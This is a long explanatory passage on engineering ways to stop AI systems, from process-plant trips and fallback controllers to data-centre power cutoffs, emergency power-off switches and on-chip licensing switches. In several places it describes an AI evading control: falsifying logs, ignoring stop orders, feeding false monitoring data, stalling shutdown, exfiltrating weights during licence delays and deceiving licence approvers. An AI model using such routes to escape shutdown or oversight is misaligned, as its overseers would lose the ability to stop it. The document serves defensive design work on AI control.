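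An AI controller trained to maximise output raises the feed to 65 kilograms a minute. The reaction now produces enough heat to raise the temperature by 2.6ºC a minute without cooling, so even with the cooling jacket at full flow, the temperature soon climbs by 1ºC a minute. It passes an alarm threshold at 90ºC and reaches 95ºC about 20 minutes after the AI raised the feed.

At 95ºC the protective system, which has its own thermometers, trips two spring-driven valves like the one on the gas vessel. The first closes the feed pipe, so nothing can flow through it even though the AI's own feed valve on the same pipe is still wide open. The second opens a separate supply of cooling water, which the AI's cooling valve cannot block, to a coil inside the vessel.

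About 220 kilograms of feed have not yet reacted. If all the cooling failed at this point, their reaction would warm the contents by another 9°C, to 104°C. The designers set the trip at 95°C to allow for this rise.

The trip responded only to temperature, so it made no difference that an AI had raised the feed, or why. The designers had to work out how fast the temperature could rise with every valve the AI controlled in the worst possible position, and make sure the trip would finish in time, but they did not have to predict what the AI would do. They could make that worst case milder by fitting a feed pump too small to deliver 65 kilograms a minute, a limit no software could override.

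All this assumes that the AI cannot disable or reset the trip, or change its limit. The trip should also remove the AI's control over the rest of the reactor. Otherwise the AI may treat the missing feed as a disturbance and try to correct it, for example by heating the vessel.

A plant with a good trip still needs a good controller. If the hazard analysis assumed that the reactor would reach 95°C once in ten years, and the AI drives it there once a year, accidents caused by a failed trip will be ten times as frequent as the company planned for.

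### Dangers that cross no limit

Suppose the AI in the same plant also controls the stirrer and has learned to save electricity by slowing it down. The feed is lighter than the liquid and now collects in a layer on top, where hardly any of it reacts. The reaction produces less heat, so the AI reduces the cooling to keep the temperature at 80°C, and every reading the trip uses is normal.

After 50 minutes, the vessel holds 1,500 kilograms of unreacted feed, enough to warm the contents by 60ºC when it reacts. Then the AI speeds the stirrer up again. The layer mixes in and reacts within minutes, releasing heat much faster than the cooling can remove it. The trip closes the feed valve at 95ºC, as designed, but the accumulated feed is already inside. The temperature passes 120ºC and heads towards 140ºC.

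Once someone has identified this danger, the remedy is simple: an interlock that stops the feed whenever the stirrer turns too slowly. But trips and interlocks cover only the dangers that the hazard analysis identified, and the people doing the analysis tend to think of the ways people run plants. The operators at Yokkaichi found that their AI moved valves in ways they would not have thought of. That made it useful, but it also means that the hazard analysis for an AI-run plant should cover every combination of settings the AI can command, including those no operator would choose. Where there are too many combinations to check, engineers can restrict the AI to fewer.

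Other harms may never push a temperature or pressure past its limit. An AI might heat and cool a vessel so often that the metal cracks after a few years, or let through a contaminant that nobody tests for. CISA and its partners suggest that, as operators gain experience, software thresholds could move from fixed set points to detecting unusual patterns. Such a detector could have flagged that the reactor was taking in feed but giving off almost no heat. The agencies also warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause needless downtime. Pattern detection is therefore better suited to alerting people or switching off the AI than to replacing a fixed-limit trip.

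### When stopping is dangerous

Closing the feed valve protects the reactor in the first example because most of the heat comes from new feed. In other processes, the danger continues after the main supply stops, or stopping the supply creates the danger.

In an oil refinery, gas burners heat oil as it flows through tubes inside a furnace. If an emergency shutdown stopped the gas and the oil pump together, the hot brickwork would go on heating the oil left in the tubes and could damage the tubes. The burners have to stop while the oil keeps flowing. Restarting is also dangerous because unburned gas may have collected in the furnace, so operators have to blow it out with air before they light the burners. In a glass furnace, the safe state is to stop production but keep the furnace hot, because the molten glass may wreck the furnace if it cools and sets.

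A nuclear reactor needs cooling after shutdown to reach a safe state, because radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay and produce heat. Immediately after the chain reaction stops, this heat is about 6% of the reactor's full output, or nearly 200 megawatts for a large reactor. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out most of the backup power for cooling, and all three cores melted.

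Robots raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, considers what a robot should do when it loses its authorisation to act. Stopping halfway through a movement can create a new risk, so engineers should define beforehand an approved way to end each action. A robot lowering a crucible of molten metal, for instance, might need to finish. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing the authorisation at random moments in tests and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan.

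### Falling back to a simpler controller

The best response to a misbehaving AI is often to disconnect it and keep the plant running under a simpler controller. This avoids the hazards of a shutdown, and operators are less likely to hesitate to use a switch that does not halt production.

Computer scientists call one version of this the Simplex architecture. The AI runs the process in normal conditions, while a separate monitor watches the process and, when necessary, hands control to a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly analysed and tested. The monitor must also be simple, and must not rely on the AI's assessment of its own performance.

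The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the plant. In the overfed reactor, it might switch at 87ºC, below the alarm. The simple controller cuts the feed to 20 kilograms a minute and runs the jacket at full flow. The feed already in the vessel pushes the temperature up by about another degree, then the temperature falls back to 80ºC in about a quarter of an hour without a trip. If the monitor waited until 94ºC, the same controller would take over too late to prevent a trip. In the stirrer example, a monitor that checked only the temperature would not help, because the temperature stays normal until the vessel already holds too much feed.

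Switching controllers must not disturb the process. A controller that starts from its own default settings might shut a valve abruptly, so engineers make it start from the current valve positions and move gradually. Gamble and Gao list a smooth transfer among the eight safeguards on Google's cooling system, along with an automatic switch to a neutral state if the AI violates a safety constraint. Operators can also return the cooling to ordinary on-site rules at any time. Here too, simply switching off the cooling would be a mistake, because any servers still running would overheat.

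An AI in a distant data centre may also stop sending instructions. The plant's controller can use a timer, much like a dead-man's switch, that starts the fallback if no valid instruction arrives for a set period. If somebody shuts down the data centre in an emergency, the plants that depend on it can then continue under local control.

A fallback that depends on people may be weaker than it appears. At Yokkaichi, switching off the AI returns the column to conventional control, but conventional controllers could never run it well on their own. An operator would have to resume adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, a job the AI has done for more than four years. Pilots practise flying by hand to keep their skills, and plant operators would need similar practice.

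### Guidance and standards

The December 2025 principles come from nine agencies in seven countries, including the cybersecurity centres of Britain, Germany and Australia. They cover operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The most definite advice concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can be unreliable and make things up. CISA and its partners also tell operators to:

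- limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control
- include failures of the AI, and ways to bypass it, in their safety procedures

The principles are voluntary. The advice on active control is also hard to reconcile with deployments such as Fadhili, which are meant to reduce manual intervention. An AI that adjusts valves all day cannot wait for a person to approve each change. The agencies partly allow for this by suggesting thresholds that involve a person only when the process leaves its normal range.

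International standards bodies have concentrated on how AI fits with functional safety, which IEC 61508 covers. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The trip on the overfed reactor is a conventional function guarding against an AI, and engineers can use existing methods to show how reliable it is. Those methods are much harder to apply to an AI inside the trip, because nobody can list all the ways a large learned model might fail. IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above.

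ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. BSI, the British standards body, lists it as current, but a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is being developed. Part 1 is to contain requirements, and two more parts will add guidance and examples. The part with examples was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed in April 2026.

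The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding law and will apply from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as robots and presses rather than chemical reactions. If a safety component uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must assess it before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer of a machine with a self-evolving control system must make sure the system keeps the machine within its defined task and space, and that people can correct the machine at any time.

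## The case for cutting power to the building

AI models run on chips, and a chip stops within a fraction of a second of losing electricity. An AI might hide its activity, falsify its logs or ignore an instruction to stop, but it cannot run without power. A circuit breaker cuts the power by using a spring to pull metal contacts apart. This works whatever software the servers are running, so the person who opens the breaker does not need to know which program is dangerous.

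*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the case for cutting power in an appendix on emergencies. Its examples are a data centre running a rogue AI and an AI that a malicious person is using for a large cyberattack. It calls shutting down such systems "relatively technically straightforward" if they are confined to data centres, though the authorities must also know which ones. They might trace the AI through the internet address of its traffic, but the paper warns that finding it could be "effectively impossible". For an AI that has spread to personal computers, the paper suggests research into shutting down parts of the grid or disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse. It leaves open whether these measures could work.

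Even at a known site, the result depends on where along the supply somebody cuts the power.

### From the grid to the chip

A large data centre takes its power from a high-voltage transmission line, for example at 230,000 volts. Transformers in a substation reduce this to tens of thousands of volts. The current then passes through switchgear, a room of large breakers that divide it among the halls, and through a second set of transformers that lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. The utility usually controls the breakers on the transmission side of the substation, and the data centre's owner controls the equipment inside the building.

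Backup power joins the supply inside the site. Transfer switches connect each hall either to the grid or to diesel generators. Below them is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which covers the seconds before the generators are ready. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three designs:

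- Central units of 2 to 5 megawatts use banks of batteries to supply many racks at once.
- Small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts sit in the racks themselves.
- Rotary units store energy in a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

After a central UPS, distribution units split the supply into circuits for the racks. Many servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, so they keep running if one circuit fails. Inside the server, the power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators next to each chip lower the voltage to around one volt.

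A site with its own gas-fired power station may have no utility breaker to open. The nearest equivalent is the valve on its gas pipeline, and batteries or stored diesel may keep the servers running after the valve is closed.

### When the utility opens its breaker

This example uses invented but plausible figures. A site draws 100 megawatts, including cooling. Its batteries last five minutes at full load, its tanks hold enough diesel for 48 hours, and stored cold water can cool the servers while the chillers restart. At two in the afternoon, the utility opens the breaker on the site's only grid connection.

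- **14:00:00.** The incoming line goes dead. The batteries take over within a few thousandths of a second, and no server notices.
- **14:00:05.** The site's controller has waited five seconds for the grid to come back. It now starts the generators.
- **14:00:20.** The generators are up to speed, and the transfer switches connect them to the halls. The batteries have used 20 seconds of their five minutes.
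- **14:03.** The chillers are back at full capacity. Pumps running on battery power have kept the cold water moving in the meantime.
- **14:14.** The network equipment has backup power too. If the AI began sending a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit line when the grid failed, it has now finished.
- **14:00, two days later.** The tanks run dry, unless somebody has refilled them. The generators burn about 27,000 litres an hour, so a 30,000-litre tanker every 67 minutes would keep the site running indefinitely.

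When the utility cuts the power as asked, batteries and generators keep the AI running with no loss of computing time. If some generators fail to start, part of the site will stop once the batteries run out, but nobody can choose which part.

Suppose somebody at the same site instead opens the breakers between the UPS and the racks. The contacts separate in less than a tenth of a second. The servers' power supplies hold enough charge for perhaps another fiftieth of a second, and then every server in the hall is off. The grid, the generators and the batteries are still working, but they are no longer connected to the chips.

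If the batteries are in the racks, the servers would keep running for a few minutes after these breakers opened, so an emergency stop has to disconnect the rack batteries as well.

### Virginia, 2024 and 2026

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centres. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, many of them disconnected from the grid simultaneously.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Protective equipment disconnected the line, then tried to reconnect it three times from each end in case the fault had cleared. It had not, so the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 megawatts of load dropped off the grid, and NERC found that all of it was data centres.

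No utility equipment had disconnected the data centres. Some of them had a control that counts voltage dips and typically switches the site to backup power after three in a minute. The site then stays on backup until a person switches it back. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

PJM, the regional grid operator, recorded a similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts on 17 February 2025. The third event was much larger. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for PJM, puts the load that moved to backup at about 3,800 megawatts, the most PJM has ever seen. PJM's own account describes two waves, the first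 of 2,970 megawatts. That drop in load raised the voltage on the grid, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to switch to backup. The waves add up to more than the total, perhaps because some sites had already started to return to grid power. Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, gives roughly 3,000 megawatts, which is close to the first wave.

The grid coped in 2024 and again in 2026. When demand suddenly falls, generators speed up and the supply's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. It peaked at 60.047 hertz in 2024 and 60.092 in 2026. In 2026, PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the rules allow 30. Voltage also rose, and operators lowered it partly by disconnecting capacitors, which raise voltage when demand is high. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, although Henry notes that conditions took longer than usual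 to settle. According to preliminary findings by the utility, Dominion, its customers were back on the grid within half an hour.

These events are discouraging for anyone hoping to stop an AI by cutting power at the substation. Thousands of megawatts of computing equipment disconnected from the grid, and the backup systems took over as designed. According to Power Magazine, owners make these systems so quick to act because switching to batteries costs nothing, while losing a rack is very expensive. However, neither the 2024 event nor the 2026 one tested a long disconnection. The grid was available again almost at once, and nobody was trying to stop fuel deliveries.

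The same events weaken the objection that a working stop could endanger the grid by suddenly removing a large AI site's demand. In 2026 the Virginia grid withstood a loss of demand more than three times as large as the demand of the computing equipment at the biggest site on Epoch AI's list. Stopping several neighbouring sites together would be riskier, and so would reconnecting them all at once. NERC warns that grid operators need to control how fast large loads reconnect.

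Regulators have responded by trying to keep data centres connected during brief faults. NERC has to file its first standards for large computing sites by the end of 2026, and in 2027 it expects to add requirements for staying connected through voltage dips. These rules concern grid stability and would not make a site easier to shut down, but they might make it easier to find. Draft rules that Wharton describes would require owners and operators to register computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. Smaller sites, many of which could run a dangerous model trained elsewhere, would not have to be registered.

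### The Brown University ladder

Colgan and colleagues at Brown University treat cutting off the grid as the last of six responses to an AI that is out of control, because it is the least precise and the most costly. Their ladder gives a reason why each response might fail:

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
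| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has been compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
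| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The sixth rung matters only if the others have failed. Colgan and colleagues see four ways this could happen: the developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the AI may have turned the developer's passwords and monitoring against the developer, or the people in charge may not agree in time that they have lost control. All four are very unlikely to happen together by chance, but a capable AI could cause them deliberately by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise stop it.

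The scenario involves harm well short of a threat to civilisation. A mid-sized company licenses the weights of a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building that houses many companies' computers. The licence gives the developer no way to switch the model off. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new passwords for itself and then begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. Throughout, it feeds the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

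Colgan and colleagues chose a moderate emergency because officials might ignore legal obstacles in an extreme one. They conclude that in a moderate emergency, disconnecting the grid is "at best a weak backstop". The authorities would first have to find the hardware, the backup supply would keep it running, and American officials have no quick and lawful way to order the cut. If private companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Colgan and colleagues also assume that the agent cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. If it can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

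This is a strong argument against the sixth rung, but people who talk about cutting the power to a building may mean the fourth. The operator of a colocation data centre can often open the breakers for one customer's racks and leave other customers' racks running, which a utility cannot do from the substation. If those breakers are downstream of the batteries and generators, backup power cannot keep the racks running. The main remaining risk on the fourth rung is that the operator refuses to act or doesn't answer the phone.

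### Emergency power off

Axios points out that no actual red button can shut off AI. Many computer rooms do have a red button by the door, installed for fire safety, which disconnects the power downstream of the backup supply.

A firefighter can make the wiring in an ordinary building safe by switching off the main breaker. In a data centre, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* explains, this may only start the generators or bring in the batteries, and a fire crew has no time to study the wiring diagrams. A utility that cuts the supply from outside faces the same problem. The emergency power off (EPO) solves it for firefighters by disconnecting the backup sources as well.

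The American rules are in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes as NFPA 70 and which local authorities adopt as law. According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* (2018), the article requires a means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room, or in a marked zone of it. A similar control must disconnect the cooling and ventilation that serve only that room, and close the dampers that keep smoke from spreading.

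A separate fire standard, NFPA 75, requires power to the electronic equipment to shut off automatically when a fire-suppression system floods the room with gas. Ventilation that would blow the gas out must also stop. The smoke detectors, control panel and breakers together form a complete safety function like those in chemical plants. But it responds only to fire, and even then the standard lets an owner keep the power on if a risk assessment shows a need.

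Owners can avoid the EPO button if their designers follow the ordinary wiring rules. Article 645 requires the button only if the designer uses its looser rules for running cables under a raised floor. The 2026 edition of the code moved some of the wording but kept this choice, according to *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a post on a building-code forum by jar546, a building official. The official admits to having enforced the EPO rule for years without realising it was optional, and says that none of the designers who objected had known this either.

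The code also exempts "critical operations data systems", which have to run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. Almost any commercial data centre could claim business continuity. To be exempt, a site needs smoke detection, fire suppression, suitable cables under the floor and an approved procedure for removing the power. Qualified staff must always be available to show firefighters how to disconnect it.

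These exemptions exist because owners fear unwanted shutdowns. Consulting-Specifying Engineer mentions untrained people pressing the button by mistake and a site knocked offline by boxes stacked by the entrance. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010) reports that, to reduce accidental and malicious shutdowns, the 2011 edition let owners negotiate a different position for the switch or, under stricter conditions, leave it out. A law requiring an emergency stop for AI would therefore reverse a concession the industry has had for 15 years.

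An existing EPO might also be less dependable than a trip on a gas plant. A contributor to *Data center*, a thread on an electricians' forum, writes that the button usually works through shunt-trip breakers on the UPS output. Like the second coil at the Salem nuclear station, a shunt trip needs current to open the breaker, so a broken control wire would disable it. A fail-safe coil would avoid this, but then any blown fuse in the control circuit would shut down a server hall, and owners already fear accidental shutdowns.

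The emergency power-off button covers only its own room or zone. One AI job may occupy dozens of rooms, and no fire code requires a control that shuts them all down at once, since a fire is normally in one place.

### Stopping in the right order

An emergency power-off (EPO) switch can turn off servers and cooling together because the servers stop producing heat almost as soon as they lose power. This makes a data centre much easier to stop than a nuclear reactor, which keeps producing heat after it shuts down. The danger is that cooling stops while the servers keep running, for instance on batteries in the racks.

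Suppose a liquid-cooled rack gives off 130 kilowatts and its share of the cooling loop holds 100 litres of water. If the chillers stop and there is no store of cold water, the loop warms by 1ºC about every three seconds, or 30ºC in just over a minute and a half. If the pumps stop as well, the chips overheat within seconds, because only the small amount of water next to them can absorb their heat. Chips normally slow down or switch themselves off before the heat damages them, but an emergency stop should not rely on that. It should cut power to the servers first and keep the pumps running for a few minutes longer to carry away the remaining heat.

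Stored data is more easily damaged. Computers hold recent changes in memory and write them to disk a little later, so a sudden loss of power can destroy those changes or leave a file half written. Well-designed databases can recover from this, though recovery takes time and sometimes fails. A training job loses whatever it has done since it last saved its progress. If it saves every half hour, it loses at most half an hour of work, which is a small loss in an emergency. Logs are harder to replace. Investigators would need them to find out what the AI had done and whether it had copied itself elsewhere, and some of that evidence exists only in the machines' memory and would be lost when the power is cut.

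The 2005 edition of the electrical code exempted industrial processes that need an orderly shutdown from the EPO rule. Consulting-Specifying Engineer gives nuclear power plants and paper mills as examples. But computers rely on software for an orderly shutdown, and in this emergency the AI may control that software. It could keep delaying the shutdown by making a storage server repeatedly report that it needed more time.

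Machine builders solve this with the category 1 stop, in which a timer cuts the power whether or not the machine has finished braking. A data centre could do the same with different delays for different equipment. The accelerators and outside network connections would lose power at once, because neither is needed to save data. The storage servers might get three minutes to finish writing, and the cooling pumps ten, before timers that no server could reset opened the breakers. The accelerators, storage and pumps would need separate circuits, which are simple to include in a new building but expensive to add to an old one.

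### A switch below all the backup power

Supporters of cutting the power can therefore accept the Brown paper's finding and propose moving the switch. They would require every large AI site to have a hard stop downstream of its last generator and battery, and to prove regularly that it works.

In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) suggests putting simple mechanical breakers with no internet connection on the power inputs of the equipment itself, where no backup supply could bypass them. Rosenfeld wants them to trip automatically and to cut power to the internet as well as to AI. Cutting power to the internet would harm far more people than just the AI's users. The placement of the breakers is the useful part of the proposal, and it would work just as well with a person giving the order at a single site.

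Such a switch would have to cut every power path to the accelerators, including both circuits feeding a server with two power supplies and any batteries in the rack. It should stay off until somebody resets it by hand, so that an automatic restart does not bring the AI back. Apart from the number of breakers, the rest of the engineering is ordinary.

A 1,000-megawatt site might have 500 central UPS units of 2 megawatts each, with one emergency breaker on each output. If each breaker has a probability of failure on demand of 0.001, at the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, the chance that all 500 open is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. At least one block of servers would keep running in roughly two emergencies out of five.

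How much this matters depends on what the AI is doing. A training job spread over the whole site would stop, because the surviving block could not continue it alone. But a finished model could keep running, because 2 megawatts can power around 150 eight-accelerator servers, each of which might hold a complete copy of the model.

Adding a second breaker in series with each existing one would cut the chance that any block stayed on from 39% to about 2.5%, if 5% of failures disabled both breakers in a pair. Nearly all of the remaining risk would come from causes that disable both at once. Operators could also send somebody to open the stuck breaker by hand, provided that the control room showed which one it was.

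Testing a power cutoff is easier at a data centre than at a refinery, where a full test of the shutdown valve stops the plant. A data-centre operator can move the work off one block, open its breakers, check that every server has lost power and then restore it. At two blocks each working day, the operator would test all 500 in about a year. These tests would not cover the single command that is supposed to open all the breakers together. To test that command, the operator could disconnect the command line from the breakers and check that the signal reached each one, or wait for a day when the whole site was down anyway. A new site could run the complete test before its first customer arrived.

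Somebody would still have to operate the switch. Sites that use the critical-operations exemption must already have qualified people available around the clock and an approved procedure for cutting the power. That procedure was written for fires, so those people would need separate instructions on when to use it against an AI that their own monitoring showed behaving normally.

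## The case for building the off-switch into the chip

A breaker downstream of the last battery can stop an AI only in a building that has one, and only if somebody knows the AI is there. But accelerators are small, valuable and easy to move. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to buyers in China. Thieves might also steal chips, and an owner might move them to a site no authority knows about. Supporters of the second position therefore want the off-switch built into the chip, so that it stays with the chip wherever it is moved.

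*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie's 2025 paper, proposes a dead-man's switch that stops a chip when its permission runs out. Permission can be withheld even if the chip is hidden. The paper explains that a chip designed to shut down on an "off" command would be unreliable, because whoever holds it can keep it off the internet and shield it from radio signals, so the command may never arrive.

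### How a security block works

The person holding the chip may want to keep it running, so the permission has to be impossible to forge. Petrie uses public-key signatures for this. The signer keeps a private key secret and uses it to give a message a signature that nobody else can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the message unaltered, but cannot use that key to sign anything.

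Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block works independently of the others:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero. The part of the chip that it controls does not work yet.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
3. A small processor on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser might be a national regulator or a group of countries.
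4. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for each nonce.
5. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. If the licence is genuine and matches the block's own nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its job until it receives another licence.

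The nonce prevents the owner from reusing a recorded licence, because the next licence has to match a new number that nobody could have predicted.

Only the blocks need to be secure. An AI that had taken over the servers, the network and the processor that carries the messages could delay or destroy licences, but it could not create one. At most, its interference would shut it down early. However, it could still deceive the people who approve the licences.

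The switch would be useless if the chip could run without its security blocks, so each block also does a small job that the chip needs, which Petrie calls essential logic. One block might route data by reading the first digit of a packet's address and sending the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. Another might add numbers. If these jobs stop, the chip's calculations come out wrong. To bypass the switch, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks one by one without disrupting these jobs. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

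### The numbers

The largest part of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have built one with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI accelerator.

A reused licence would work if a block happened to produce a nonce that the authoriser had already signed. To estimate the chance of this, Petrie counts the licences that a large scheme would issue in five years, assuming 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day:

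1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹²

The paper gives the result as 36 × 10¹², which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. This error doesn't change the conclusion. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an old licence is about 1 in 10²⁶, compared with the paper's 1 in 10²⁵. If every block on those million chips produced a new nonce every second, the first match would take about three billion years on average, and it would unlock only one block.

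### False trips and shared weaknesses

In plant engineers' terms, each block is a channel, and a few of the chip's thousands of channels, perhaps even one, can trip it. This makes an unwanted stop more likely. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's working life, and one failure were enough to spoil the chip's results, about 1% of chips would fail for this reason, or 1,000 at a site with 100,000 accelerators. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects manufacturers to control the risk as they do for the many other ready-made circuits on a chip.

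The opposite failure, in which the chip keeps running without permission, would probably have a common cause, such as a flaw in the blocks' shared design, because ten thousand blocks are hard to attack one at a time. Variety reduces this risk, as it does in a plant, so Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use a counter instead of random numbers, in case the random number generator is faulty. Others would use different encryption methods, including some that should withstand quantum computers.

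One kind of block would share a list of 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser instead of using encryption. Each licence would have to supply 50 of those bits, chosen at random by the block. After 100 licences, someone who had recorded them all might know half the list. They would typically still have to guess 25 of the bits in the next licence, which could take 2²⁵, or about 34 million, attempts. If the block allowed one attempt per second, trying them all would take about a year.

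A stolen private key would be worse than a flawed block, because the thief could write valid licences for every chip that accepts that key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent organisations to cooperate before anyone can sign a licence.

### How long a licence should last

A chip receives no licence if the authoriser refuses one or if the cable is cut, and it cannot distinguish between the two. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to repair the connection or send the nonces and licences by satellite or on a storage device.

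The drawback is that a chip also keeps running for days after it is refused a licence. Suppose the chip tops up its allowance to *L* hours of work every *r* hours. When the licences stop, for whatever reason, it has between *L* − *r* and *L* hours left. It is sure to survive an outage of *L* − *r* hours, but it may run for *L* hours after a refusal.

| Allowance after each top-up | Time between top-ups | Outage the chip is sure to survive | Longest run after a refusal |
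|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 3 days | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days |

More frequent top-ups narrow the gap between the last two columns, but no choice of *L* gives both a fast stop and a long tolerance for outages. With ten-minute licences, a short fault at the authoriser would shut down every chip in the scheme. With three-day licences, a dangerous AI could keep working for three days after the authoriser decided to stop it, whereas the trip on a gas plant had 30 seconds to work. In those three days, the AI could send out more than 300 terabytes over the 10-gigabit line in the previous section's example, or about 300 copies of a one-terabyte model.

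The real delay could be longer than the table shows, because the allowance is measured in operations, not hours. A three-day licence would last six days on a chip running at half speed.

Petrie's switch is therefore much better suited to stolen and smuggled chips than to emergencies. A thief has to unplug a chip to take it, and its allowance is zero when it is next switched on. The same feature would help in an emergency at a known site. If somebody opened the breakers between the batteries and the chips, even for a moment, every chip there would lose its allowance. Even if the owner restored the power, the chips would not work until the authoriser issued new licences.

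Another way to shorten the delay is to add an "off" command for chips that can still receive one. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when it receives a 64-byte message from a trusted monitor. Checking that the message is genuine takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a millionth of a second. Forzani also tried to hide the message in ordinary-looking sentences that the AI would process without noticing the command, but their statistically unusual wording made them detectable. The circuit also stores a secret key on the chip, which Petrie's main design avoids doing because an attacker might extract the key.

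### Firmware, security modules and sealed enclosures

Earlier proposals put the check in fewer places. The quickest to introduce would use firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the example of a licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles on one chip, which is about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Manufacturers could send the new firmware to chips they had already sold, and Petrie thought this might be possible within a year. The chips would need to reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, prevent a return to older versions, and keep a record of used licences that the owner could not alter. Public documents suggest that the H100 has these features.

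If one release of a firmware switch contained a flaw, chips that never installed the correction could escape the scheme indefinitely. Owners could also save up licences and use them after the regulator stopped issuing them. The embedded design makes this harder because each licence must match a nonce that the block has produced. People with the right equipment could also attack the hardware that checks the firmware, although Petrie expected this to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise presents firmware licensing as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not as perfect security.

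*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current operating licence. CNAS noted that related technology was already widely used. iPhones, for instance, use on-chip checks to block unauthorised apps. But manufacturers do not usually design these features to resist a well-funded attacker who can examine the chip in a laboratory. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make them strong enough.

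The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world, with a tamper-proof enclosure around both. Because the second processor can read the data going in and out, it can enforce more detailed rules than on and off. For example, it might require a licence only for very large training runs, or check that a model has passed a safety test. The chip's owner alone or a group of governments could set the rules.

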